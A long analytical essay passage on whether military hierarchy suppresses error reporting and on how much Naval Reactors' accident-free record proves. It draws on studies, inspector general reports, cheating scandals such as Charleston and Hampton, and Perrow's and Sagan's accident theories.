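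SUBSAFE is still the best reply to this objection, because it has never depended on one famous leader. It relies on routines, including audits and annual training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. But routines can weaken too, and in the mid-1980s reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat SUBSAFE's standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had set up the independent safety office only in 1985, more than 20 years after Thresher sank. The office's audits helped expose the decline, and the Navy's chief engineer ordered a wider review, which became more urgent after NASA lost Challenger.

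## Does rank suppress the reporting of errors?

SUBSAFE's auditors can find a missing weld record but not a doubt that a sailor never mentions. Critics of military command argue that rank produces this kind of silence, which it might do in three ways. The simplest is fear of punishment, since a sailor who reports his own mistake, or his chief's, may end his career. Another is filtering, in which superiors whose careers depend on good results soften bad news before passing it up. The third is learned dishonesty. If headquarters demands more than anyone can do and accepts only reports of success, people get used to signing false reports.

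### Why more reports can mean a safer unit

Comparing the number of error reports in organizations with more and less hierarchy can lead to the wrong conclusion. Amy Edmondson encountered this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected well-led units with good working relationships to have fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors.

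A colleague who had seen neither the error rates nor Edmondson's survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses tended to talk openly about mistakes in units with high rates and were more likely to expect blame in units with low rates. Edmondson concluded that the rates partly measured how willing people were to report. Eight units is a small sample, and she could not know how many errors each unit really made. But a commander who rewards units with few reported errors may well be rewarding those that are less willing to report them.

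Military accident figures are just as hard to interpret. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) covers accidents outside combat. In fiscal year 2016, the Air Force and the Army had almost the same rate of Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, at 0.96 and 0.93. For Class C mishaps, the least serious that the commission studied, the Air Force's rate was 36.13 and the Army's was 6.37. The Air Force may have had more minor accidents, partly because it flies different aircraft, or the Army may have left more of them unreported. The commission found that Class C investigations were inconsistent and often incomplete, so its figures don't show which explanation is right.

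A better test would compare what people report with an independent record of the same events, such as data from flight recorders. Department of Defense policy already required the services to collect such data and to set up programs to learn from aviators and mechanics about hazards, but the commission found that the department was not enforcing it.

### Fear of punishment

The commission's clearest evidence of fear came from pilots who became unwell in flight. From 2013 to 2018, the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps recorded 1,417 "physiological episodes," whose symptoms included disorientation, exhaustion and signs of oxygen shortage. The commission was confident that more had occurred but could not say how many. Some pilots did not realize they had experienced an episode. Others were reluctant to report one because doctors might then ground them. Many aviators also thought that people would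 blame the pilot rather than the aircraft.

The commission visited more than 200 organizations and met thousands of people of all ranks, promising not to attribute their comments. This got people talking, including a junior Marine who said his unit was reusing disposable $5 aircraft filters because it had missions to fly and no money for new ones. Such meetings are a good way to learn that a fear exists, but they do not show how many people share it.

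Rank has little to do with pilots' fear of being grounded. A colonel can be grounded for medical reasons just as a lieutenant can. Civilian pilots also need medical approval to fly, so they have the same reason not to report a dizzy spell.

Accident investigators have a code for "rank/position intimidation," for cases where someone's seniority contributed to a mishap. It was not among the three codes they applied most often to Class A mishaps. Those were for procedures not followed correctly, poor assessment of risk and wrong choices of action. This is only weak evidence that intimidation is rare. An expert at one of the services' safety centers told the commission that about three in ten Class A reports, and seven in ten Class C reports, cited no human-factors code. It is also harder for investigators to establish why a copilot said nothing than to establish that a pilot skipped a step.

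### The Teixeira case

In April 2023, FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, on suspicion of posting classified documents on the social media platform Discord. He later pleaded guilty. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing, so he had access to top secret networks, but his job did not require him to read the intelligence on them. The FBI believed he had started posting classified information as early as February 2022.

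According to the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), people in his unit noticed suspicious behavior four times:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him looking at intelligence and told his supervisor. Nobody made a written record.
- In September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had done so.
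- In October, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with information that seemed to be top secret. His superiors ordered him to stop his research.
- In January 2023, someone caught him looking at intelligence again.

Members of the unit wrote memos about the last three incidents. After the fourth, someone finally spoke to security officials, but gave them a "substantially minimized version" of the concerns and none of the memos. The inspector general found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they were required to report what they knew and intentionally did not. Those who knew the most feared that security officials might "overreact." If any of the three had come forward, the leaks might have ended several months earlier.

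Fear of superiors does not explain this well, because the three people who held back were senior to Teixeira and the officials they avoided were security specialists rather than their own commanders. They may have worried that an investigation would ruin a young airman's career or disrupt the unit's work. Supervisors in a civilian intelligence agency could easily have the same worries.

The case is better evidence of filtering. Senior members of the squadron knew about three of the four incidents before security officials heard the milder account, and the inspector general found that the full story apparently never got above the squadron. The habit of using the chain of command probably made this worse. The reporting rules were inconsistent, and some members wrongly believed that telling a supervisor fulfilled their duty to report, which left the supervisor to decide whether the people who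 could investigate would hear about it.

The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also removed the wing's commander. These penalties make it riskier for supervisors to stay silent. They could also discourage supervisors from writing memos, because a memo proves what its author knew.

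### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Small losses of information at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose that news of a fault must pass through five people to reach the commander, starting with the technician who notices it, and that each passes on 80 percent of the bad news they have. The commander then hears about only about a third of the faults the technician notices (0.8⁵, or 33 percent). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real organization.

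Now suppose an independent channel, such as a safety office with its own inspectors, catches half of all problems. It will catch half of the 67 percent that the chain loses, so the commander learns of about 66 percent of all problems.

| Illustrative arrangement | Bad news that reaches the commander |
|---|---|
| Five people, each passing on 80% | 33% |
| Three people, each passing on 80% | 51% |
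| Five people, each passing on 90% | 59% |
| Five people at 80%, plus an independent channel that catches half | 66% |
| The same, but the channel learns only what the technician reports | 56% |

In this model, the independent channel helps more than removing two levels or halving the losses at every level, but its value depends on where it gets its information. Suppose the technician is so afraid that she reports only 40 percent of the problems she sees. The chain then delivers 16 percent of them. A hotline that catches half of what she is willing to report would raise this to only 28 percent, whereas inspectors who independently find half of all problems would raise it to 58 percent. Naval Reactors uses both, with its own staff in the shipyards and separate letters to the director from captains and laboratories.

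The model leaves out a great deal, including how serious each problem is. People probably pass on serious problems more often than trivial ones, so a smaller share of the important reports may be lost. The model also treats each report as either delivered or lost, but superiors often pass on a weaker version, as Teixeira's squadron did. A weakened report can be worse than none, because the person who receives it thinks he knows what happened.

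### Learned dishonesty

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes an Army in which officers routinely sign false reports and the recipients often know they are false. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired Army officers at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, including staff at the Pentagon.

The problem starts with requirements that nobody can meet. Wong and Gerras cite a 2002 study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the required training and paperwork as they prepared to deploy. But officers rarely felt able to report that they had fallen short. An officer who truthfully reported 85 percent would stand out among colleagues who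 all claimed 100 percent.

Officers usually began these discussions by denying that they had ever made a false report. After about 20 minutes they would start to hint otherwise. One captain described squads that had their smartest member take an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. Another had spent months reporting that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone tried to move them. In one brigade, the commander's situation report was due on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies wrote theirs on Wednesday, which meant the companies had to describe events that had not happened yet.

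Officers on the Army staff in Washington did not believe the figures they received. "We don't trust our compliance data," one said. Under learned dishonesty, therefore, a commander knows that some reports are false but cannot tell which, whereas under filtering he may sincerely think all is well.

Some officers said they lied only about things that did not matter. They told Wong and Gerras that calls for help under fire were prompt and accurate, because everyone understood their purpose. But officers drew the line in different places. Some thought it acceptable to conceal an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. Some units did not report contact with the enemy, to avoid making the slides that each report required. One captain falsified how close a lieutenant was to a bomb when it exploded, because he feared that a medical evacuation would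 leave the platoon without a leader.

Wong and Gerras did not conduct a survey, so their examples cannot show how many officers lie or how often. They did show that the problem was not new. In 1970, researchers at the Army War College had found inaccurate reporting to be "rampant throughout the Army." Wong and Gerras also thought inaccurate reporting might exist in most large bureaucracies.

Rank still makes the problem worse. Every headquarters can add requirements for the units below it, and a captain cannot simply refuse them or quit when they become absurd. Wong and Gerras wanted senior leaders to decide which requirements were necessary, so that junior officers would not have to choose which ones to lie about. They also blamed careerism, which grew stronger as the Army shrank and officers competed for fewer posts. One officer said that he and his colleagues were "all kind of vultures,"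 waiting for whoever told the truth.

### Mountaineers, hospital staff and carrier crews

None of these cases separates hierarchy from the rest of military life. *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams* (2015), by Eric Anicich and colleagues, comes closer. It covers 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more also died. The pattern appeared in group expeditions but not solo ones, so it probably had something to do with how team members treated each other. In a separate experiment, expert climbers expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better but share less information.

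This evidence about rank is indirect because the study concerns national culture rather than a chain of command. Nobody recorded what climbers on these expeditions noticed but did not say, and countries also differ in ways that statistical controls can miss. Still, the study suggests why armed forces might accept some silence, since the same hierarchy that discourages objections may help a team reach its goal.

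David Gaba and colleagues found a better safety climate among naval aviators than among hospital staff, which suggests that rank does not generally silence people. Their paper, *Differences in Safety Climate Between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (2003), compared answers to 23 similar questions from employees of 15 hospitals and aviators in 226 squadrons. Among aviators, 5.6 percent of answers suggested a poor safety climate, compared with 17.5 percent among hospital staff. The figure was 20.9 percent in high-hazard parts of the hospitals, such as operating rooms and emergency departments.

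Hospitals also have steep hierarchies, so the comparison does not show that rank is harmless. The questions covered safety in general, and people who describe their unit favorably may still hide their own mistakes. Some military pilots later told the aviation commission that they were reluctant to report physiological episodes. But Gaba's results are hard to reconcile with the view that a military organization must be worse than a civilian one at making people feel responsible for safety.

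Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported stronger evidence against that view in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). On the US aircraft carriers they observed, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations immediately if he saw danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might later question his judgment, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him publicly if he was right.

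This arrangement worked partly because of rank. Senior officers had given the lowest-ranking sailors this power and could order everyone else on the deck to respect it. However, the researchers studied carriers as examples of unusually reliable organizations, so these crews may not be typical. A loose tool on a flight deck is also a visible danger that could kill the person who reports it. A sailor who would halt a landing because of it might still keep quiet about a mistake he made last week, or about a deployment schedule he thought was unsafe.

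### The Pentagon's changes since September 2025

On 30 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of senior military leaders that he was changing how the Pentagon handles complaints and mistakes. He said that people had "weaponized" the inspector general system, which investigates waste, fraud and abuse and lets people make complaints without going through their chain of command.

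Hegseth's memo gives inspectors general seven days to decide whether a complaint is credible. According to MeriTalk, they must dismiss complaints that are not credible, including those filed more than a year after the event, and must track people who file repetitive or frivolous ones. The Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that the memo also ends anonymous complaints.

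A separate memo on discrimination and harassment complaints, published in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025), replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones, so an official knows who complained. It also directs the services to hold accountable anyone who knowingly files false complaints or repeatedly files frivolous ones.

There are reasonable arguments for some of this. According to Reuters, some current and former officials agree that people can use complaints to settle scores. Under the discrimination memo, officials can delay an accused person's promotion only if an investigation suggests the complaint will probably be upheld. Investigators can question a confidential complainant further more easily than an anonymous one. The memo also proposes legal protection for what people tell the officials who take their complaints.

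Most near misses and technical mistakes would never reach an inspector general. But people need somewhere else to go when a superior ignores a report or punishes them for making one. Someone worried about a hazard may not have enough evidence to satisfy an investigator within a week. People may also need more than a year to recognize a pattern. The cheating at Malmstrom, for instance, went on for two years. Someone whose first complaint fails must risk a reputation as a repeat complainant to try again.

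The tone of the speech may matter as much as the rules. Bakaj, a former employee of the inspector general's office, argued in Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) that the speech had "chilled the ability for anybody to come forward." People who complain still have some protection, because the inspector general's duties include investigating retaliation against whistleblowers and attempts to stop service members from contacting Congress, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *About the DoW Office of Inspector General*. In the illustrative model, if an independent channel caught a quarter of problems instead of half, the share reaching the commander would fall from 66 to 50 percent.

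Hegseth's changes to personnel records could have the opposite effect. He said leaders with "forgivable, earnest or minor infractions" should not have to carry them "in perpetuity," according to ABC News (2025). If the services apply this fairly, an officer who admits an honest mistake will have less to lose. Together, the changes make it safer to report one's own mistake but riskier to report someone else's, and the second kind of report matters more when a superior is at fault.

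Hegseth also ordered cuts to mandatory training, which is close to what Wong and Gerras recommended. If the services make real cuts, officers will have fewer courses to lie about. But his memo on physical fitness creates a new temptation to lie. It requires the services to record test scores rather than just passes and failures, include them in evaluations, and hold leaders accountable if their units do not enforce the standards. The Air Force did the opposite after the cheating at Malmstrom, when it stopped recording missile officers' test scores. Wong and Gerras mention that an Army promotion board had found evaluators exaggerating sergeants' heights to keep the sergeants within the weight limits.

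The new complaint rules will be hard to judge by the number of complaints, because a fall could mean that fewer people are abusing the system or that more people are afraid to use it.

### Rank or career stakes?

Filtering has the strongest connection to rank, because it depends on news passing through several people in order of seniority, and military custom discourages anyone from skipping a level. But a civilian organization can be built the same way, as NASA was when engineers' worries about Columbia never reached the managers running the mission. The number of levels and the lack of another way to report problems probably matter more than whether the organization is military.

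People fear punishment mainly because their careers are at stake. The nurses in Edmondson's study feared blame although they were not under military command, and a military pilot who hides a dizzy spell does so to keep flying. Military superiors can, however, punish more severely than civilian ones, and their subordinates cannot easily leave. This probably makes the fear worse in some units, but Gaba's survey suggests that fear does not have to dominate.

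Learned dishonesty comes only partly from rank. Any large bureaucracy can require more than its people can do, and competition for promotion gives them a reason to lie about it. Rank makes the requirements harder to refuse. An Army captain who had to fit 297 days of training into 256 could not cut the extra 41 days on his own authority, but a general who controlled the requirements could have.

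## How much does the Naval Reactors record prove?

The claim that US naval reactors have never had an accident comes from Naval Reactors, which runs them. It also collects the reports, decides what counts as an accident and publishes the totals. If career worries and impossible requirements lead soldiers and airmen to leave things out of their reports, sailors could do the same. The record therefore needs checking before anyone uses it as an argument for military custody.

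### What the record covers

The newest total, more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors, comes from a description of the program in *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a profile of a sailor in a local newspaper, The Canadian Record. The figure is plausible because the official total was about 5,500 in 2003 and has grown by roughly 100 a year since, which is consistent with a fleet of about 100 reactors.

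In its 2025 overview, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says that "there has never been a reactor accident," and that no release of radioactivity has harmed people's health or the environment. An older American statement, the *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a similar qualification. Both statements do not rule out harmless releases, which the program has every year.

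*Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the program released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in 2025, as it has every year since 1971. Farther out, ships have released at most 0.4 curie a year since 1973, less than the natural radioactivity in a cube of seawater 100 yards on a side. These totals exclude tritium and carbon-14. The program releases less than 200 curies of tritium a year, almost all of it far from land, and less than 100 curies of carbon-14. Cosmic rays produce vastly more of both. The program excludes tritium because the amount it releases is too small to have a measurable effect on the environment.

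Radiation doses are also low. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, give these averages for 2025, in rem, a unit of radiation dose:

| | Total dose of everyone monitored | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyards | 236 rem | 0.009 rem |
| Fleet | 104 rem | 0.006 rem |

Combined radiation exposure was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted the current federal limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before the federal government did. The program says that nobody has exceeded 5 rem since the late 1960s, so someone may have done so in the first year or two after it adopted the limit.

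The term "reactor accident" is harder to define. The exposure report offers one fairly constant test. The Department of Energy must appoint an investigation board when someone receives an external dose of 10 rem or more, and Naval Reactors has never had such a case. But this test measures harm to people, and an accident can destroy much of a reactor's fuel without giving anyone nearby that large a dose. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, and the most exposed workers received around 4 rem.

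Outsiders cannot learn much from the number of smaller events either. The program calls its more serious radiological mistakes "incidents," and has gradually widened the term to cover smaller ones. This keeps people looking for problems, but as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, it means counts from different periods cannot be compared.

The claim also covers only reactors. Thresher and Scorpion sank with 228 people on board, and the program assesses the wrecks for whether radioactivity might escape. It argues that the fuel will stay intact because its protective cladding corrodes only a few millionths of an inch a year. According to Bruce Rule, a reactor shutdown contributed to the Thresher sinking. Even if he is right, the sinking would not count as a reactor accident, because the reactor shut down safely.

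### What a clean record can show

Even if naval reactors have never suffered an accident as serious as a core melt, the risk is not zero. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of having none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−*rT*). Statisticians often calculate a 95 percent upper bound on *r*, which is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. Here it is about 3/*T*.

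For 7,500 reactor-years without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is one per 2,500 reactor-years. The newer total of 7,700 lowers it only slightly, to about one per 2,570. At that rate, 97 operating reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the absence of accidents alone cannot show this.

By the usual estimate, US commercial reactors had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in about 4,500 reactor-years. At that rate, 7,500 naval reactor-years would produce 1.7 melts on average. The chance of none would still be about 19 percent, so a naval program no safer than commercial plants could have had the same clean record through luck.

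The commercial total of 4,500 reactor-years is several years out of date. Adding up the number of US power reactors operating each year since the late 1950s gives roughly 5,100 by the end of 2025. With this figure and the newer naval total, the expected number of naval core melts falls to 1.5, and the chance of none rises to 22 percent.

Counting the accident at Fermi 1 makes a much bigger difference. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in this power reactor near Detroit, and part of the fuel melted. A fair comparison should probably include Fermi 1, even though its experimental, sodium-cooled design was unusual in the industry, because the naval total includes experimental plants too. The Naval Sea Systems Command counts 33 different core designs, and the submarine Seawolf originally had a sodium-cooled reactor.

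The calculation also treats the commercial melt rate as known, although one or two accidents give only a rough idea of it. A better method is to assume that both programs have the same unknown rate and calculate the chance that every melt would be commercial. Commercial plants account for 5,100 of the combined 12,800 reactor-years, or 40 percent. A single melt would therefore have a 40 percent chance of being commercial, and two melts would have a 16 percent chance of both being commercial.

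| Totals used | Melts counted | Expected naval melts at the commercial rate | Chance of no naval melt, if that rate is exact | Chance that all melts are commercial, if both programs are equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 commercial, 7,500 naval | Three Mile Island | 1.7 | 19% | 38% |
| 4,500 commercial, 7,500 naval | Three Mile Island and Fermi 1 | 3.3 | 4% | 14% |
| 5,100 commercial, 7,700 naval | Three Mile Island | 1.5 | 22% | 40% |
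| 5,100 commercial, 7,700 naval | Three Mile Island and Fermi 1 | 3.0 | 5% | 16% |

The figures lean in the Navy's favor, but they are compatible with the two programs being equally safe. Someone who counts Fermi 1 and treats the commercial rate as exact could conclude that naval reactors are almost certainly safer, though the last column does not support that much confidence.

Accident rates also change over time. Both commercial melts had happened by 1979, and US power plants have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another. A reactor-year also involves different work in each fleet. Commercial plants run near full power most of the time, while ships spend long periods in port. But a naval reactor has to change power quickly and survive battle damage, and most of its operators are young.

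The comparison is even weaker evidence that the military as a whole, not just Naval Reactors, can run reactors safely. A military crew was operating SL-1 when it exploded in 1961, although a civilian contractor was in charge of the plant. If SL-1 counts, US military reactors have had one destroyed core in a little over 7,700 reactor-years, while commercial plants have had one or two in 5,100. The difference between those rates is not statistically significant.

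None of this means that naval reactors are dangerous. The shielding, the backup equipment and the time that operators have to correct a mistake are better evidence of their safety than the accident count. Engineers can also learn from near misses, which are much more common than accidents, but only if crews record them honestly.

### Stolen exams and false records

Naval Reactors trains operators on two converted submarines moored at Charleston, South Carolina, where about 300 experienced sailors serve as instructors. The instructors have to qualify again before they may operate the training reactors. Sometime before 2007, someone copied the written tests for one of the jobs, engineering watch supervisor, from a Navy computer.

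*Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) describes how sailors used personal email, disks and thumb drives to share what they called the "Pencil Files," which contained all 600 answers for five versions of the test. Each candidate also received a "Pencil Number" identifying the version to expect. Answers stolen once could be used for years because the school used the five versions in a predictable order and had hardly changed the questions since 2004, although the rules required it to change them often.

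The cheating lasted at least seven years. Investigators implicated 78 enlisted sailors. Admiral John Richardson, then the director of Naval Reactors, expelled 34 from the program, and the Navy began discharging them. He suspended the punishment of two and cleared 32. The other ten, whom he considered the ringleaders, remained under criminal investigation.

Richardson explained at a press conference (Department of Defense, 2014) that, besides passing the written test, candidates had to satisfy a three-person oral board and show that they could operate the plant. As far as he knew, those other parts were sound. He removed the suspects, had the remaining operators tested again, and kept the reactors shut down until he was satisfied that they could restart safely. The extra examinations probably protected the reactors, but some of the people teaching the fleet's future operators had cheated to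 get the job.

Many people had a chance to notice the cheating. Richardson's representatives worked at the site, and outside inspectors watched the instructors on duty, but they had reported no major concerns. When the news broke, the Navy's inspector general had spent about four months examining how the program ran its tests and training. These overlapping checks should make it hard to hide a problem from the director, but they did not expose the cheating, perhaps because it took place in private email while the inspectors were watching how people ran the plant.

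A sailor eventually reported the cheating. On 4 February 2014, the day after he learned of it, Richardson told reporters that the sailor had been asked to join in and had recognized it was wrong. He described a "climate of introspection" in the program. Investigators later said the sailor came forward because seeing news reports about the cheating at Malmstrom a few weeks earlier had made the sailor more worried about being caught.

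This still compares well with Malmstrom, where nobody came forward and the Air Force learned of the cheating by accident from phones seized in a drug case. But the same accident helped expose the Navy's cheating, because the sailor in Charleston had read about Malmstrom. If the drug investigators had never looked at those phones, the Pencil Files might have circulated for longer.

The Charleston case also provides rare direct evidence of why people stayed silent. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that investigators found 32 people aboard one training ship had known about the scheme. Seven said they had not reported it because they feared repercussions. The sailor who finally reported it had hesitated because he thought so many others were involved. Most of those who knew did not give fear as their reason, and some may have kept quiet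 because they were cheating too.

Naval Reactors at first thought its sailors had different motives from the missile officers. Schneider and Jacobson (2014), in *A New Nuclear Cheating Scandal Surfaces Within the Navy*, reported Richardson's view that pressure for perfect scores did not seem to be a factor. After meeting each of the accused, he told Burns that they had described a stressful workplace and little risk of getting caught. Some kind of pressure therefore contributed to the cheating at Charleston, even if it was not pressure for perfect scores.

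The investigation included more than 950 interviews with over 800 people, some conducted by representatives of the fleet's home ports. Richardson said he began it unconvinced that only one unit was involved and ended it believing that the cheating had not spread. But investigators were looking for more cheating, which is a much narrower task than studying the program's wider culture. They could conclude that sailors elsewhere had not used the Pencil Files and still not know whether those sailors would report a friend who falsified a log.

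Richardson mentioned an earlier "comparable incident" aboard a submarine in 2010. News reports at the time identified the submarine as USS Memphis, where crew members had cheated on nuclear training exams and the Navy removed the captain. This case is harder to dismiss as a problem with one school, because it involved people serving together at sea.

A 2007 case aboard USS Hampton involved reactor safety more directly. For about a month, sailors skipped required daily tests of the water that cools the reactor and recorded false results. Crews control the chemistry of this water because the wrong mixture slowly corrodes the metal around it. The Navy discovered the deception in a routine review, said the reactor was not damaged, and relieved the captain of command.

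Hampton's case is the most troubling of these for anyone who relies on the program's record. The captain, the laboratories and the field offices can all write separately to the director, but if they rely on the same false log, their letters will all be wrong. Damage from bad chemistry can also appear so late that the sailors who skipped the tests have already moved to other posts.

Some suppliers and shipyard workers have also falsified test results or ignored safety requirements. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty in 2021 to faking strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. According to federal prosecutors, she had done it for more than 30 years. The foundry discovered the fraud in 2017, when the person preparing to replace her noticed suspicious results. In 2024, the shipyard at Newport News, Virginia, disclosed that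 some welders had knowingly failed to follow required procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers.

SUBSAFE, not Naval Reactors, is responsible for hull castings, so the foundry case is not evidence against the reactor program. But SUBSAFE also depends on written evidence and frequent audits, and a single employee deceived it for decades. An auditor who checks that a test certificate exists will not discover that someone invented the numbers on it.

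The people in these cases were a tiny share of the program's workforce, which included 16,000 sailors in 2014. None of them caused a reactor accident. Still, false records went undetected for a month on Hampton, and stolen answers went undetected for at least seven years at Charleston. The Navy probably hasn't found every case.

### Who checks Naval Reactors

In April 2026, Admiral William Houston, the program's director, told senators that "transparent regulatory oversight" strengthened trust in Naval Reactors (Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). For most purposes, Naval Reactors regulates itself, writing and enforcing its own safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs but does not license the ships' reactors, and Congress exempted the program from the independent board that oversees safety at the Department of Energy's other defense nuclear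 sites. Houston also approved the latest radiation and environmental reports.

The program does divide the work of checking. At each shipyard, a representative of the director has at least one assistant who audits radiological controls full-time. The people who keep workers' dose records are independent of the technicians who supervise radioactive work. Technicians must stop anyone who is working unsafely. These are serious safeguards, but everyone involved ultimately answers to the same director.

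The best outside evidence comes from the General Accounting Office. Its auditors spent 14 months reviewing the program's Department of Energy facilities for a 1991 report, and concluded that the program's laboratories measured and reported radiation doses accurately. Doses were lower overall than at commercial plants or the department's other sites. The auditors read many of the program's internal reports, so their judgment carries more weight than one based on a tour and briefings.

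Their review has limits. It covered land-based facilities rather than ships at sea, and it is now 35 years old. The reports included blown fuses and loose wires, which is a good sign because it suggests that crews were reporting very minor problems. But reading reports could not have revealed a false chemistry result that nobody had reported.

Other reviewers have looked at parts of the program. In 1983, federal occupational health researchers judged that the chance of unreported accidents or undocumented exposures at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard was "extremely small." The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbors, and its results were consistent with the Navy's. A White House program assessment, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, gave Naval Reactors its top rating, "Effective," but it mainly judged goals and management rather than inspecting safety.

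Together these reviews make it unlikely that the Navy has hidden a disaster. A large release near shore would leave traces in harbor mud that civilian laboratories could find. A badly damaged reactor would put a ship out of service, and many sailors, shipyard workers and contractors would have to keep the secret for life. Anything hidden is more likely to be smaller, such as fuel damage that stayed inside the reactor or a dangerous mistake that someone corrected in time.

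The program's figures on injury claims show how self-regulation can affect even an honest record. Its table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury, 73 of which led to an award. The Navy considers all of those awards unjustified. In 2020 it discovered that the table had left out 73 claims because the Department of Veterans Affairs had given it incomplete data. Of those claims, 43 had succeeded, so earlier versions were missing more than half of the awards.

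Since 2023, the program has stopped adding new veterans' claims to the table because it does not accept the medical reasoning behind the awards. In 2025, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128, more than the total number of awards in the table. The Navy may well be right about the science. Most of these claimants had received less than 1 rem over their careers. By the standard estimate, 1 rem raises a worker's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent.

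Naval Reactors disclosed all of this in its own report, but a reader who saw only the table would get the wrong impression. The office decided what to leave out of the table, even though its own record was at issue. An outside regulator might have reached the same scientific conclusion and still insisted on counting every award.

The program's accident record also does not include the cost of cleaning up. Houston told the senators that Naval Reactors had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for old buildings and facilities that it must remove. These liabilities are consistent with the claim that the program's releases have been harmless, but they make "no accident" a poor summary of everything it will leave behind.

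### Normal accidents and hidden near misses

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who proposed normal accident theory, would not have accepted a clean record as proof of safety. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) drew on the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open while an indicator led the operators to think it had closed. Neither fault was very unusual, but the combination caused trouble because the operators did not understand it in time.

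Perrow thought that a system was prone to such accidents if it was both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. The operators of a reactor that is losing its coolant may have only minutes to act. A post office may be complicated, but it is not tightly coupled, because a lost parcel can wait until morning.

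Fermi 1 is an unusually good example of Perrow's argument that safety devices are also parts that can fail, and that each one gives the other parts a new way to interact. The reactor's designers had added a plate to keep melted fuel from collecting in a dangerous shape. The plate came loose, blocked the coolant and caused fuel to melt.

The naval record is hard to use against Perrow because he did not predict how often normal accidents would happen. He could say that Rickover's designs reduced the coupling by giving operators more time, and that 7,700 reactor-years may still be too few for such an accident to occur. But a theory that fits any number of safe years is little help in choosing between two programs. Perrow did expect more accidents like Three Mile Island fairly soon. Chernobyl and Fukushima followed abroad, but American power plants have not had another core melt.

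Scott Sagan, a political scientist, made the objection more specific in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Using declassified records and interviews with people who had been involved, he found a long series of near misses in the US military's control of nuclear weapons. The military's record there had also seemed excellent, since no weapon had ever exploded by accident or without authority. Military discipline and the obvious stakes should have made this a hard case for Perrow's argument.

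One of them took place on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the wrong alarm to sound, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

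Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a real satellite came over the horizon. The warning system had multiple radars so that they could check each other, but that morning the others could not correct the mistake before the report went out.

Sagan was especially interested in why the military had learned so little from such events. People who had made mistakes had reasons to keep quiet, and their commanders had reasons to describe a near miss as proof that the safeguards had worked. He also doubted that strict discipline and loyalty always help. They can make people follow procedures, but they can also lead a unit to hide its mistakes from outsiders to protect its reputation. Hampton and Charleston are small examples of this.

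Sagan's findings do not show that Naval Reactors has a similar hidden history. Nuclear command connected bombers, missiles, radars and headquarters across a continent, and many of its worst moments came from parts that had never worked together before. A submarine's reactor plant is much more self-contained, and its crew practices emergencies constantly. Naval Reactors also asks for written reports of near misses, which Sagan found missing in many of his cases.

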